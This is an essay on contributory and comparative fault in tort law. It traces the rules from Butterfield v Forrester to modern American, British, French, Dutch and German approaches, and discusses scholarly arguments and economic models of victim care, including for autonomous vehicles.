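Under the older rule, a victim whose own fault contributed at all to the harm recovered nothing. Lawyers usually trace this rule to *Butterfield v. Forrester* (1809), in the English court of King's Bench. A man in Derby who was repairing his house had put a pole across part of the road. Butterfield left a pub at eight o'clock on an August evening, rode "violently" through the streets and hit the pole. The pole was still visible from 100 yards away, and there was no evidence that he was drunk. The jury found against him.

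Lord Ellenborough, the chief justice, held that the rider, Butterfield, could recover only if the obstruction was the defendant's fault and Butterfield himself had taken ordinary care. The trial judge said that the accident seemed to be entirely Butterfield's own fault. That is hard to accept, since the accident would not have happened without the pole. Lord Ellenborough's reasoning doesn't depend on that view, because he treated the man who blocked the road as at fault and still refused to make him pay.

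The rule had parallels elsewhere in Europe. Jansen explains that Roman lawyers generally assumed that either the defendant or the victim was solely responsible for a loss. Later jurists accepted that both could be at fault, but many held that the victim's fault cancelled the defendant's. They relied on a Roman maxim that originally concerned legacies, not accidents.

A few American states, including Maryland and North Carolina, still bar victims from recovering any damages if their own carelessness contributed to the harm. *The Legal Duty to Incorporate Mistakes of the Victim* (Visscher, 2008) mentions a 1967 North Carolina case in which a cyclist turned left without looking behind him, collided with an overtaking car and recovered nothing.

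### Last clear chance

Courts soon found the complete bar too harsh and made an exception. In *Davies v. Mann* (1842), which Open Casebook's *Contributory and Comparative Fault* reprints, the plaintiff had tied his donkey's front feet together and left it to graze beside a road about eight yards wide. A wagon drawn by three horses came down a slight slope at a "smartish pace", with the driver some way behind the horses, and killed the donkey. The owner still won 40 shillings.

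The defendant argued that the donkey could have moved out of the way if its owner hadn't tied its feet. The court replied that this made no difference if the driver could have avoided the animal by taking ordinary care. One of the judges pointed out that otherwise people could justify driving over a man asleep in the road.

This became the doctrine of last clear chance. A careless victim could recover damages if the defendant had a later opportunity to prevent the accident and negligently missed it. But the doctrine was as extreme as the rule it softened, because the court had to decide whose mistake came last and put the whole loss on that party.

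The doctrine would benefit the designers of autonomous machines, because they usually make the important decisions months or years before an accident, and the operator or the victim nearly always has the last chance to prevent it. In Tempe, investigators who looked only for the last missed opportunity would have concentrated on Vasquez and given little weight to Uber's decision to disable the Volvo's emergency braking.

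### Comparative fault

Under comparative fault, a court need not hold only one party responsible. In Britain, the *Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945* abolished the rule that victims who were partly at fault could recover nothing. When victim and defendant are both at fault, the court must reduce the damages by as much as it thinks "just and equitable", considering the victim's "share in the responsibility for the damage". The Act still contained those words in June 2026.

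The legal scholar Steele notes that the first draft of the bill divided liability among all the parties whose fault had caused the loss, and so treated each as potentially liable to the others. The Act Parliament passed deals only with how much the victim can collect.

California made the change through its courts. In November 1968, Nga Li turned left across three lanes of a Los Angeles street towards a petrol station. A taxi came over the crest of a hill at about 30 mph, went through a yellow light and hit the back of her car. The trial judge found both drivers negligent, the taxi driver for going too fast and Li for turning when the taxi was dangerously close, so she recovered nothing.

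In *Li v. Yellow Cab Co* (1975), the Supreme Court of California reversed that judgment and replaced the complete bar with comparative fault. Its main reason was that if liability depends on fault, the amount of liability should depend on the amount of fault. It also noted that juries often ignored the old rule and reduced a careless victim's award instead, with haphazard results. The court abolished the last clear chance rule as well, because careless victims no longer needed an exception to the complete bar and keeping the rule would give them a windfall. Three years later, in *Daly v. General Motors*, it extended comparative fault to claims about defective products.

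The court in *Li* had to choose between two versions. Under pure comparative fault, victims can recover something however great their share of the fault, as long as the defendant has some too. Under the other version, victims recover nothing once their share reaches 50 percent. If the victim has lost $100,000, the rules produce these awards:

| Rule | Victim 20% at fault | Victim 55% at fault |
|---|---|---|
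| Complete bar | $0 | $0 |
| Pure comparative fault | $80,000 | $45,000 |
| Comparative fault with a bar at 50% | $80,000 | $0 |

Last clear chance, where it applied, would have given the victim the whole $100,000 in both cases.

Without a threshold, a victim who is 55 percent at fault for a $100,000 loss still bears $55,000 of it, and the defendant pays only the remainder. This weakens the argument for the threshold, which is that it is wrong for people to recover from someone who was less at fault than they were. Under the threshold, a victim who is 49 percent at fault receives $51,000, while one who is 50 percent at fault receives nothing, although no court can measure fault that precisely. The court in *Li* pointed to Wisconsin, where the threshold had led to many appeals about whether the victim's negligence equalled the defendant's. Jurors who know about a threshold may also adjust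 their percentages to avoid it.

California chose the pure version, but most American states now have a threshold. In many of them, the victim loses the claim only if her share of the fault is more than 50 percent, so a victim who is exactly half at fault recovers $50,000. Florida, whose example the California court had followed, added this threshold for most negligence claims in 2023.

### When one defendant cannot pay

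A machine's designer and operator are often different parties, and one of them may be insolvent. Suppose an accident causes the victim $100,000 in losses, and the victim is 20 percent at fault, the designer 30 percent and the operator 50 percent. The victim is entitled to $80,000 in total, but the operator has no money or insurance.

Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the whole $80,000 from the designer. The designer can then claim $50,000 from the operator, but that claim is worthless if the operator is bankrupt. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the victim of a bankrupt operator gets only the designer's $30,000. A compromise used in some places divides the operator's unpaid $50,000 between the victim and the designer in proportion to their fault (20 to 30), so the victim bears $20,000 of it and the designer $30,000.

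| Rule | Designer pays | Victim bears |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| Several liability | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| Missing share divided | $60,000 | $40,000 |

The argument for joint and several liability is that the designer's negligence was a cause of the whole injury, even though the operator's was too. Someone has to bear the insolvent operator's share, and it seems unfair to leave it to a victim who was hardly at fault. The argument is weaker when the victim is more at fault than the solvent defendant. Suppose damages are $100,000 and the victim is 55 percent at fault, the designer 20 percent and the operator 25 percent. A state with pure comparative fault and joint and several liability would make the designer pay $45,000, more than twice its own share. In such a case, it seems fairer to divide the operator's share between the designer and the victim,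 because the risk of insolvency then falls on everyone who was at fault.

*Li* left this problem open. In *American Motorcycle Association v. Superior Court* (1978), the Supreme Court of California kept joint and several liability but allowed a defendant who had paid more than its share to seek a contribution from the others. California's voters limited the rule in 1986. Defendants remain jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills and lost wages, but each pays only its own share of compensation for pain and suffering.

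The threshold is also harder to apply when there are several defendants. If the victim is 40 percent at fault and the designer and operator are 30 percent each, a victim with a $100,000 loss recovers $60,000 in a state that compares the victim's fault with the defendants' combined fault, but nothing in a state that compares it with each defendant's fault separately.

### How courts set the percentages

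British courts consider how blameworthy each party was and how much each party's conduct contributed to the damage, which they call its "causative potency". One party can be more blameworthy while the other's conduct contributed more to the damage. In *Stapley v. Gypsum Mines* (1953), two miners were told to pull down an unsafe roof before working under it. They tried and gave up, and one of them went to work under the roof, which fell and killed him. Both had disobeyed, but only the man who died had gone under the roof, so the House of Lords raised his share of the responsibility from 50 to 80 percent.

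The UK Supreme Court's *Jackson v Murray and another* (2015) shows how uncertain these judgments are. In January 2004, about 40 minutes after sunset, a school minibus stopped on an unlit country road in Scotland and put on its hazard lights. A 13-year-old girl got off, walked behind the bus, paused and ran into the road. A car coming the other way at about 50 mph hit and severely injured her.

The driver could see the bus from at least 200 metres away, but he did not slow down. He said in evidence that if children ran out unexpectedly, it was "not his fault". The trial judge disagreed, because a careful driver would have foreseen that somebody might cross, however foolishly, and would have slowed to between 30 and 40 mph. At that speed, the girl would have got across in front of the car. But the car was only 30 or 40 metres away when she stepped out, so she had either failed to look or badly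 misjudged the danger.

Three courts divided responsibility in three ways on the same findings of fact:

- The trial judge called the girl's conduct "reckless folly" and put her share at 90 percent.
- The Scottish appeal court reduced it to 70 percent. It held that she had been careless but not reckless, that a 13-year-old lacks an adult's judgment, and that the driver's speed had mattered a great deal.
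- The Supreme Court reduced it to 50 percent, by three judges to two.

For every £100,000 of damage, the girl would therefore have received £10,000, then £30,000 and finally £50,000. Lord Reed, for the majority, couldn't see how the appeal court had arrived at 70 percent when it had already said that the driver's conduct had more causal weight than the girl's and that he was substantially to blame. Lord Hodge, dissenting, agreed that 90 percent was too high but thought 70 percent was within the range of reasonable opinion. In his view, the driver had merely failed to anticipate a foreseeable risk while driving well below the 60 mph limit, whereas the girl knew the road and the bus driver had warned her about running across it.

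Lord Reed accepted that no court can show that its percentage is correct. The driver's fault was breaching a duty to someone else and the girl's was neglecting her own safety, so the court was, in his words, "not comparing like with like." This is a reason not to read the percentages as a scale of culpability. The judges took a more serious view of the driver's conduct in the last judgment than in the first, but he had not become more culpable in between.

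Lord Reed and Lord Hodge discussed several earlier cases in which a negligent driver hit a careless pedestrian:

| Case | What happened | Pedestrian's share |
|---|---|---|
| *Ehrari v. Curry* | She stepped straight in front of a car going at a reasonable speed, and the driver reacted too slowly | 70% |
| *Eagle v. Chambers* | She was walking down the middle of a well-lit road at night, and a driver affected by alcohol failed to see her | 40% |
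| *Baker v. Willoughby* | He failed to notice an approaching car whose driver had a clear view of him | 25% |
| *McCluskey v. Wallace* | She was ten and crossed without looking, and an attentive driver could have avoided her | 20% |

The pedestrian's share of responsibility is highest when she appears suddenly and lowest when the driver had plenty of time to avoid her. The idea behind last clear chance is therefore still one factor among others. Courts also consider that a car can do much more damage to a pedestrian than the reverse. In *Eagle*, the Court of Appeal said that a pedestrian would rarely bear the larger share unless she had suddenly moved into the car's path.

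Autonomous vehicles will often produce better evidence about timing than human witnesses. Data from Uber's car show that its radar detected Herzberg well before impact, which makes her case look more like *Eagle* than *Ehrari*.

### Seat belts

English courts avoid most of this inquiry in seat belt cases by using fixed percentages. In *Froom v Butcher* (1976), Lord Denning distinguished the cause of the accident, which was the other driver's negligence, from the cause of the damage, which included the victim's failure to wear a belt. British law did not yet require people to wear one, but he considered it careless not to. He proposed a reduction of 25 percent if a belt would have prevented the injury altogether, 15 percent if it would have made the injury a good deal less severe, and nothing if it would have made no difference.

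Lord Denning accepted that a more careful assessment would depend on how negligent the driver was and whether the victim had any excuse. He rejected that approach because both sides would dispute these points at great expense, when the only remaining issue was usually how much to pay.

The Court of Appeal's decision in *Pearson v Anwar* (2015) shows a drawback of this simplicity. A 23-year-old man had been texting a friend in the front seat of a taxi. Worried about the speed, he was trying to fasten his seat belt when the driver lost control on ice while overtaking parked cars and hit an oncoming vehicle. His head struck the pillar beside the windscreen, leaving him paralysed in all four limbs. If he had been wearing the belt, he would probably have had whiplash for three to six months. The trial judge found the driver far more blameworthy but still reduced the damages by 25 percent, and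 the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal.

The passenger's lawyer pointed out that at a slightly different angle his head would have hit the less dangerous windscreen. The objection has some force because, although fixed percentages make the law predictable, the amount a victim loses depends largely on luck. A 25 percent reduction takes £250 from a £1,000 claim and £2.5 million from a £10 million claim, though the carelessness may have been the same.

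American courts found seat belt cases harder when the complete bar was common. In *Derheim v. N. Fiorito Co.* (1972), a truck turned across the path of a motorist who was not wearing his seat belt, and the collision broke his kneecap. A surgeon was ready to testify that a belt would have prevented the injury. The Supreme Court of Washington excluded this testimony, partly because under the complete bar the motorist could have lost his entire claim against the driver who had caused the crash.

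### France: most pedestrian fault does not count

Some countries protect pedestrians and cyclists from having their compensation reduced for carelessness in most cases. In France before 1985, according to the French lawyer Delebecque, defendants in road accident cases always blamed the victim or pleaded an unavoidable event, and the courts usually divided the liability. Under the *Loi n° 85-677 du 5 juillet 1985*, known as the Badinter law, pedestrians, cyclists and passengers hurt in an accident involving a motor vehicle recover in full for their injuries unless their own fault was both inexcusable and the sole cause of the accident. Drivers do not have this protection.

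Victims under 16 or over 70, and people with a severe disability, have even stronger protection. They lose their claim only if they deliberately sought the injury. The driver or keeper of the vehicle cannot avoid liability by blaming a third party. Because the law covers keepers as well as drivers, the victim of a driverless car would still have somebody to claim against.

French courts define inexcusable fault narrowly, as a deliberate and exceptionally serious act that exposes the victim, without good reason, to a danger he should have recognised. *L'introuvable faute inexcusable du cycliste* (Bigot, 2019) discusses a decision by France's highest civil court about cyclists who chose to ride on a main road instead of the cycle path. The court held that this was not inexcusable fault, even though their bicycles had no lights or reflectors and they knew both the road and the danger.

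Most of the 1985 law's articles were still unchanged in 2025. The law protects a careless victim's claim for personal injury, but not for property damage. In a law exercise from the Université d'Orléans, a car damages a cyclist's bicycle. The cyclist's own fault can reduce or defeat his claim for the bicycle, although the same fault would not affect a claim for a broken leg.

### The Netherlands: 50 and 100 percent

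Under Dutch law, a motorist is generally liable for injuring a cyclist or pedestrian. According to Visscher, the Dutch Supreme Court has limited the usual reduction in damages for the victim's fault.

Ordinarily, a Dutch court first divides the loss according to how much each side contributed to it, whether or not anyone did wrong. It then adjusts the result if fairness requires, for instance because one mistake was much worse than the other. For cyclists and pedestrians aged 14 or over, the Supreme Court has added a minimum of 50 percent. Suppose an adult cyclist loses €100,000 and her own conduct contributed 70 percent. She receives at least €50,000 instead of €30,000. If the driver's faults contributed 60 percent, she receives €60,000. A child under 14 receives the full €100,000. Neither rule applies if the victim acted with intent or recklessness bordering on intent, which the courts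 had never found in a child when Visscher was writing.

In one case, a tram driver coming up behind a 29-year-old cyclist rang the bell twice and took his foot off the power, but the cyclist turned left in front of the tram without looking or signalling. An appeal court held that the driver had done nothing wrong. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the cyclist's mistake was likely enough that a driver had to allow for it, and made the driver's side bear at least half the loss.

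The minimum doesn't apply if the victim's mistake was too unlikely for the driver to expect. In another case, an adult cyclist rode through a red light at full speed while a stationary bus blocked his view, and a second bus hit him at a moderate speed. The Supreme Court held that the second bus's driver was not liable at all. It is hard to see why turning left without looking is foreseeable but riding through a red light is not, unless the difference is how long each driver had to notice the danger.

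### Germany: the danger of operating a vehicle

German law makes the keeper of a motor vehicle strictly liable for injuries caused by its operation. According to an outline from the Universität Potsdam, the keeper can avoid this liability in cases of force majeure, meaning an event from outside the vehicle's operation that nobody could foresee or prevent. A pedestrian's carelessness does not count as force majeure, but it can reduce what the keeper pays.

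Courts therefore weigh the victim's fault against the *Betriebsgefahr*, the danger that comes from operating a vehicle. DGUV, the association of Germany's public accident insurers, reports a case in which a woman crossed a road without paying attention to the traffic. The lower court held that she was so negligent that the vehicle's keeper owed nothing. On the evidence, the appeal court found no fault on the driver's part, but it still held the defendants liable for a third of the loss.

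Courts do not always give weight to the danger of operating the vehicle. In another decision reported by DGUV, a car was travelling through a town at no more than 40 km/h, and nothing had made it more dangerous than usual. The appeal court held that the pedestrian's serious violation completely outweighed the ordinary danger of the car.

German law does not hold children under seven responsible for harm they cause, and since 2002 it has extended this to children under ten in accidents with motor vehicles, unless they acted deliberately. Courts apply the same age limits when deciding whether a child victim shares the fault. In a case reported by DGUV (2009), a child of six and a half bore none of it. From the age of ten until 18, responsibility depends on whether the young person was mature enough to understand the danger.

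### Protection or excuse?

Suppose an adult pedestrian loses 100,000 dollars or euros in a car accident for which she was 55 percent at fault. She would receive nothing in Maryland, 45,000 in California, at least 50,000 in the Netherlands and the full 100,000 in France. In Germany, the amount would depend on how the court weighed her fault against the danger of the car.

Jansen gives two reasons for such protection. Children and elderly people cannot fully cope with modern traffic, and society needs road accident victims to receive compensation, which normally comes from the driver's insurer. Visscher adds that a small child who runs into the road may not have made a mistake in the economic sense, since being careful is extremely difficult at that age. The driver therefore has to take more care if the child can't.

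Neither of Jansen's reasons fully explains why a healthy adult pedestrian who ignored a red light should receive full compensation. The first doesn't apply to her, and the second would also justify compensating injured drivers, however careless they were. A better reason is that cars create most of the danger on the road, so their keepers should pay for it as part of the cost of driving. That reason supports ignoring the pedestrian's fault less clearly than it supports the German approach, which counts the danger of the vehicle even if nobody drove badly.

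Visscher objects that requiring drivers to allow for mistakes by people who could easily have taken care makes those people less careful and forces drivers to take more care than they should have to. This objection applies less to the Dutch minimum, because a careless adult can still lose up to half of her compensation. Under the French rule, she has no financial reason to be careful, though she still has her own safety to protect.

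A pedestrian's carelessness still has legal consequences for her under French law. If it also damages the car, the owner can generally claim the cost of the repairs from her.

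## Reasons for reducing a careless victim's compensation

A pedestrian who carelessly damages a car should pay for the repair because she has harmed its owner. It is harder to explain why her carelessness should reduce her compensation for her own broken leg. Simons (1995), in a chapter of *Philosophical Foundations of Tort Law*, treats this as a puzzle. A speeding driver wrongs the people he endangers, but a pedestrian who risks only her own safety wrongs nobody, so it is unclear why a driver who hits her should pay her less than he would pay a careful person.

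To isolate the problem, Simons assumes that reasonable care by either the injurer or the victim would have prevented the whole injury. He also assumes, at first, that the victim's carelessness endangers nobody else.

### Fault, or the price of a choice

According to Simons, calling a driver negligent means that society wants the driver to take care, and an offer to pay for the damage doesn't make careless driving acceptable. Strict liability, by contrast, can apply to conduct that society doesn't want to stop, such as blasting rock with every precaution.

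The same distinction applies to victims. A victim is negligent if she should have acted otherwise. But a court might also reduce her compensation because she was free to take the risk and should bear part of the loss if it turns out badly. Simons calls this "victim strict responsibility".

Simons's main example is the seat belt. A surprising number of American courts, like the one in *Derheim*, refused to count a missing belt against the victim. Simons suggests that, because so many people rode without one, judges may not have thought of it as conduct that needed to change. On the strict responsibility view, a court doesn't have to decide whether the passenger should have worn a belt, because even if he was entitled to ride without one, the negligent driver shouldn't have to "subsidize" his choice. Where the law requires seat belts, it is easier to say that the passenger was simply careless.

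Simons raises a serious objection to calling victims negligent. A driver has a duty to take care whether or not anyone sues him, whereas a victim has to take care only if she wants full compensation. This suggests that nobody really thinks a careless victim should have acted differently. Simons replies that people may have moral duties to themselves, as Kant believed, and that neglecting such a duty could limit what a person may claim without giving anyone else a right to sue. But he accepts that people are often entitled to risk their own safety, so strict responsibility may explain many reductions that courts attribute to fault.

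Simons also notes that a careless pedestrian can harm the driver in ways that reducing her compensation doesn't remedy. She may force him to swerve, and if he hits her, he has to live with having injured someone. A passenger without a seat belt doesn't make anyone swerve, and the driver is less directly involved in the injuries the belt would have prevented. Simons therefore thinks that a pedestrian's inattention is more likely to be real negligence than a passenger's failure to wear a belt. The harm to the driver's conscience largely disappears when the car drives itself.

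In *Munn v. Algee* (1991), a Jehovah's Witness who was badly hurt in a car accident died after refusing a blood transfusion. In assessing damages, the court held that her religious beliefs could not justify the refusal. Simons thinks the result is easier to defend if the court doesn't call her decision unreasonable, and says instead that she was entitled to refuse but the negligent driver had no duty to pay for what followed. The court then doesn't have to judge her faith, but this reasoning doesn't fully explain why she should bear the cost. The driver's negligence had forced the choice on her, and Simons agrees that she hadn't consented to the risk.

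### Selfish drivers and foolish pedestrians

An old argument for reducing a careless victim's compensation is that both parties were at fault, but Schwartz (1978) argues in *Contributory and Comparative Negligence* that the two kinds of fault differ. He uses a test from the American judge Learned Hand, under which people are negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. A driver who won't spend $60 to remove a $100 risk to other people fails this test, and so does a pedestrian who won't spend $60 to remove a $100 risk to herself. Schwartz considers the pedestrian merely foolish, whereas the driver puts his own interests ahead of other people's.

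Simons finds that selfishness doesn't explain every case of negligence. A woman who drives home drunk late at night on an almost empty road mainly endangers herself, and if she hits a pedestrian, she has treated his safety no worse than her own. A therapist who fails to detain a dangerous patient may gain nothing from the decision. Both can still be negligent. A driver who would speed even if he were certain to pay for all the harm he caused might not count as selfish either, but that would be a poor reason to excuse him.

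It is also unclear how much concern people owe to themselves. A parent who drives more cautiously with children in the car isn't necessarily careless when driving alone.

The contrast with selfish drivers still gives courts a reason to hesitate before criticising a victim. Most people want to avoid being hurt, so someone who knowingly accepts a danger may have had a good reason. Simons has less sympathy for a pedestrian who dodges speeding cars for the thrill of it. The reason for hesitating also hardly applies to a pedestrian who was daydreaming, because she hadn't weighed the risk.

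### Total welfare

Hand's test seems to apply equally well to victims. If a precaution would cost the pedestrian less than the injuries it could be expected to prevent, she should take it, because otherwise the total cost is higher than necessary.

Simons objects that cost-benefit analysis is a way of comparing the interests of different people. When the harms and benefits fall on the same person, she may value them differently than a jury would. Economists usually let people judge their own interests, so it is odd for them to say that a pedestrian is mistaken about hers. Schwartz similarly imagines an unusually curious person who walks into a dark room because he cares more about satisfying his curiosity than about the risk of falling.

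One reply is that the pedestrian's injury also concerns the driver, who will have to pay for it. Simons answers that this doesn't show she acted wrongly. He is right that it doesn't make her blameworthy. But if the law would otherwise pass her losses on to the driver, the driver has a fair reason to ask her to bear some of them, which is close to what Simons means by strict responsibility.

The welfare argument also seems to require victims to spare negligent people the cost of their own negligence. Simons thinks this objection is easy to exaggerate, since a victim is free to do nothing and accept a smaller award.

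### Moral parity

Under the principle of moral parity, people may demand from others only as much care as they take themselves. If a pedestrian sues a driver for not paying attention, the driver can point out that the pedestrian wasn't paying attention either.

This argument is most persuasive when two inattentive drivers collide, since each endangered the other in the same way. It is less persuasive when a daydreaming driver hits a daydreaming pedestrian, because the driver's mistake was likely to injure someone else, while the pedestrian was likely to injure only herself. Comparing fault is even harder with a self-driving car, because there is no obvious way to weigh a pedestrian's momentary lapse against a design decision that a company made over several months.

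Parity also gives strange results under strict liability. If a manufacturer has to pay even when it took every precaution, parity might seem to require victims to bear any harm they helped to cause, even if they were careful. Simons doubts that anyone should take the principle that far, but its supporters then need to explain why it applies to negligence and not to strict liability.

Parity also does not determine how much compensation the victim should lose. Taken literally, it might give her half her damages whenever both parties were at fault. Simons sees advantages in comparing their degrees of fault instead, partly because a court can then expect less attention from people who endanger only themselves.

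### Forfeiting part of a remedy

Another possibility is that careless victims forfeit part of their right to compensation. An old version of this idea requires anyone who asks a court for help to come with "clean hands". Forfeiture has the advantage of not treating the driver's and the pedestrian's wrongs as the same kind. The law could reserve forfeiture for extreme carelessness, or for carelessness that endangered other people.

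It is hard to explain why people should lose part of a legal right through ordinary inattention. Simons considers the legal scholar Wendy Gordon's suggestion that if a victim shows little regard for his own safety, the person who injures him may do the same, at least when paying damages. Simons answers that a driver may not take greater risks with a reckless person's life than with a prudent one's. If someone puts a low value on his own life, full compensation might be a way for the law to treat it as valuable. A person who risks his own safety also benefits from choosing to do so, but he gets no such benefit when a driver disregards his safety.

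### Carelessness that endangers others

The case for reducing compensation is stronger if the victim also endangered other people. A motorist who drives at night without lights may be hurt in a collision or may hurt somebody else, and it is often a matter of luck whether he becomes the claimant or the defendant. His conduct is also harder to defend as a private choice, and more like that of the negligent driver he is suing.

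Schwartz objects that this counts the same fault twice. If the motorist without lights injures someone, he already has to pay that person. His own claim concerns an injury to himself, so the danger he posed to others should not affect it.

Simons replies with an example in which a precaution costs $50 and would prevent $40 of expected harm to the victim and $40 to others. Neither benefit alone would justify the expense, but the precaution is worth taking because they total $80. If the victim did not take it, a court that considered only the danger to him would wrongly conclude that he had been careful enough.

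This shows that danger to others can help decide whether a victim was careless. It is less clear that such danger should reduce what a negligent defendant pays if none of those people was hurt. The argument is more convincing when the defendant was one of the people in danger, as in most collisions between cars. A pedestrian who steps out in front of a self-driving car mainly risks her own life, but hard braking or a swerve could injure the passengers.

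### An unfairness that doesn't depend on equal fault

Although Schwartz rejects the comparison between selfish and foolish conduct, he supports reducing careless victims' compensation. He argues that a victim's foolishness affects only herself until she sues, when its consequences reach the defendant. He thinks it would be unfair to ignore her conduct completely, since the accident wouldn't have happened without it. But he also thinks it would be wrong to let her foolishness cancel the defendant's negligence, so the fairest solution is to divide the loss.

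Schwartz admits that this is a common-sense judgment, not a deduction from a general principle. Its weakness is that an accident may also depend on something innocent the victim did, such as leaving home at eight o'clock. The argument therefore works only if her foolishness matters in some way beyond having helped to cause the accident. Many people will think it does, but the argument offers little to persuade those who don't.

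In a later paper, *Victim Fault and Victim Strict Responsibility in Anglo-American Tort Law* (2012), Simons argues that courts usually go wrong when they treat victims and defendants alike. He points out that the law already departs from equal treatment. If a man falls while drunk and a doctor treats his injuries negligently, the doctor can't reduce the damages by blaming him for the fall. The victim's fault may also be irrelevant if the defendant had a duty to protect the victim from his own vulnerability. That rule could easily cover the designer of a robot for confused patients. Other victims recover nothing, for example if they voluntarily accepted the risk.

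Simons suggests telling juries to treat a risk to others as a more serious fault than a risk to oneself. This would fit Lord Reed's remark in *Jackson v Murray* that the court was not comparing like with like. Careless pedestrians would also keep a larger share of their compensation in claims against drivers and car makers.

None of these arguments for a reduction requires the driver or designer to be less culpable.

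### Who takes care under each rule

Economists usually defend these reductions as a way to prevent accidents. If careless people receive less, they have more reason to be careful. The standard test of this argument is a model in which a driver and a pedestrian each decide whether to take care, knowing what the law will make them pay.

Suppose an accident would cause the pedestrian a loss of 10,000, and care costs each of them 300. The risk is 10 percent if neither takes care, 6 percent if one does and 2 percent if both do. The expected total cost is lowest when both are careful:

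| Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One of them | 300 | 600 | 900 |
| Both | 600 | 200 | 800 |

If the law never makes the driver pay, he has no financial reason to take care. The pedestrian bears the whole loss, so she spends 300 on precautions to reduce it by 400, and the total cost is 900.

Under strict liability without a victim-fault defence, the pedestrian gains nothing by spending 300 on care, because the driver must compensate her fully either way. The driver takes care because it costs him 300 and reduces his expected damages by 400. The total is again 900, but now the driver takes care instead of the pedestrian.

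Now suppose that the driver is strictly liable unless the pedestrian was careless, in which case she recovers nothing. Taking care costs her 300, and she bears no other loss. If she is careless, she can expect to lose at least 600, so she takes care. The driver therefore knows that he will have to compensate her if he hits her. Carelessness would cost him 600, while care costs him 300 plus 200 in expected damages, so he takes care too.

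Under negligence, the driver pays only if he was careless. Care costs him 300 and frees him from liability, whereas carelessness would cost him at least 600 in expected damages. He therefore takes care, and the pedestrian bears any remaining loss. She can expect to lose 600 if she is careless and 500, including the cost of care, if she is careful, so again both take care.

| Rule | Driver | Pedestrian | Total cost |
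|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Careless | Careful | 900 |
| Strict liability, no defence | Careful | Careless | 900 |
| Strict liability, careless victim gets nothing | Careful | Careful | 800 |
| Negligence | Careful | Careful | 800 |

Under negligence, a careful driver owes the pedestrian nothing, so she takes care to protect herself even if the court would never reduce her award for carelessness. In this model, the incentive argument for reducing a careless victim's compensation therefore applies only under strict liability.

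The model also doesn't determine who should bear the costs. Under strict liability with a defence, the driver bears 500 of the 800 and the pedestrian bears 300, while under negligence the driver bears 300 and the pedestrian 500.

Visscher notes that under strict liability, comparative fault encourages victims to take care only if the reduction in compensation is large enough. In this example, the reduction has to be more than half. When the driver is careful but the pedestrian is careless, the expected loss is 600, and she will spend 300 on care only if she would otherwise bear more than 300 of that loss.

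A smaller reduction can raise the total cost above what it would be with no reduction. Suppose a careless pedestrian loses 28 percent of her compensation. If both are careless, she can expect to lose 280, so she won't spend 300 on care. The driver can expect to pay 720 if he is careless, or 732 if he spends 300 on care and pays 72 percent of the remaining 600. He therefore stops taking care too, and the total cost rises to 1,000.

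Schwartz finds a similar problem when a precaution by either person would be enough. If the driver could remove a $100 risk for $68 and the pedestrian could remove it for $70, and each expects to bear about half the loss, neither will act. If the driver had to pay the whole loss, he would spend the $68.

### Whether victims respond to the rule

These calculations assume that people know the law and think about it before they cross the road. Schwartz doubts that they do. Many people don't know the rules about compensation, and a pedestrian who crosses carelessly can't tell whether the car that hits her will have a negligent driver.

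She also knows that compensation may not cover everything. Schwartz imagines a $100 risk with a 60 percent chance that somebody else will be liable. If damages cover 80 percent of the loss and a lawyer takes a third of them, the right to compensation is worth $32, so she still has a reason to spend up to $68 on avoiding the accident.

In the example of the driver and pedestrian, a pedestrian who bore 68 percent of her loss would save 272 by taking care, slightly less than the 300 that care costs. But money is a poor substitute for health, and she might regard the injury as a loss of 20,000 when the court would award her only 10,000. Taking care would then save her 400 in uncompensated harm, which is more than it costs, so she would take care even under strict liability without a defence.

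Schwartz's other doubts are psychological. A worker whose hand strays into a machine hasn't weighed the pros and cons of paying attention, so a rule about damages is unlikely to affect him much. His employer may have more influence over his behaviour than he does, since people are more likely to wear comfortable safety goggles and less likely to make mistakes when they aren't exhausted. A manufacturer has less control over a machine's users than an employer has over employees, but it can still design the machine so that carelessness is less likely to cause injury.

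Schwartz cites American workers' compensation, which pays injured employees whether or not they or their employers were negligent. The industrial accident rate fell sharply in the years after states adopted this system. If the old rule against compensating careless workers had been an important incentive to be careful, accidents should have increased.

This is useful evidence against the idea that people become reckless once they are sure of compensation. But employers now had to pay for accidents that weren't their fault, which gave them a stronger reason to make workplaces safer. Safer workplaces could have hidden an increase in carelessness among workers. Workers had also lost the right to claim for pain and suffering, so they still had a reason to avoid injury.

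### When the designer chooses the machine's care

Talley (2019), in *Automatorts*, an unfinished working paper, adapts the economic model to self-driving cars, whose responses the designer has to choose in advance.

In Talley's model, the designer pays to extend the range of situations that the car can handle. The car always avoids an accident within that range, but outside it only the other person can prevent a collision. Pedestrians and human drivers can still adapt to unfamiliar situations.

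Suppose a car can handle half the situations it meets, and the figures for risk and care are the same as before. If the pedestrian can't tell which situations the car can handle, her overall risk is 5 percent without care and 3 percent with it. Care would prevent an expected loss of 200 but cost her 300, so she will stop taking care even if she bears the whole loss. This also minimizes the total cost, which is 500 if she is careless and 600 if she is careful, excluding what the designer spent. On these figures, her care stops being worthwhile once the car can handle more than a quarter of situations.

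So it isn't always a problem if safer machines make people less careful, but it becomes one if people overestimate what the machine can do, ignore losses that somebody else will pay for, or can't tell automated cars from ordinary ones. In the example, care prevents an expected loss of 400 when the pedestrian meets a careful human driver and 200 when she meets an automated car. If the two look alike, she should keep taking care until half the cars are automated. Talley agrees that the right amount of care then depends on the mix of traffic.

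If a person can see that an automated car has met a situation it can't handle, she should usually take more care than she would near a human driver, because she can't rely on the car to avoid her. Talley suggests that the law might then require more care from her. This would be fair only if the car's difficulty were obvious. In Tempe, Herzberg had no way of knowing that the car's software was misclassifying her.

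Talley then asks which rules would lead the designer to spend the right amount on safety. Suppose pedestrians recognise the situations that the car can't handle and take care only in those. Each situation costs 900 on average, with 600 in expected injuries and 300 in care. If the designer is never liable, it has no reason to spend anything on safety. Under strict liability without a defence, pedestrians take no care, so the designer expects to pay 1,000 for each situation and spends too much on avoiding such situations.

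Strict liability with a victim-fault defence works better, because pedestrians take care when the car can't. A negligence rule that judges the design can also work better. But under both rules, a designer who pays ordinary damages expects to pay only 600 per situation, because pedestrians bear the cost of their own care. The designer may therefore make the car less capable than it should be. Under negligence, this happens if falling short of the required standard and paying damages is cheaper than meeting it.

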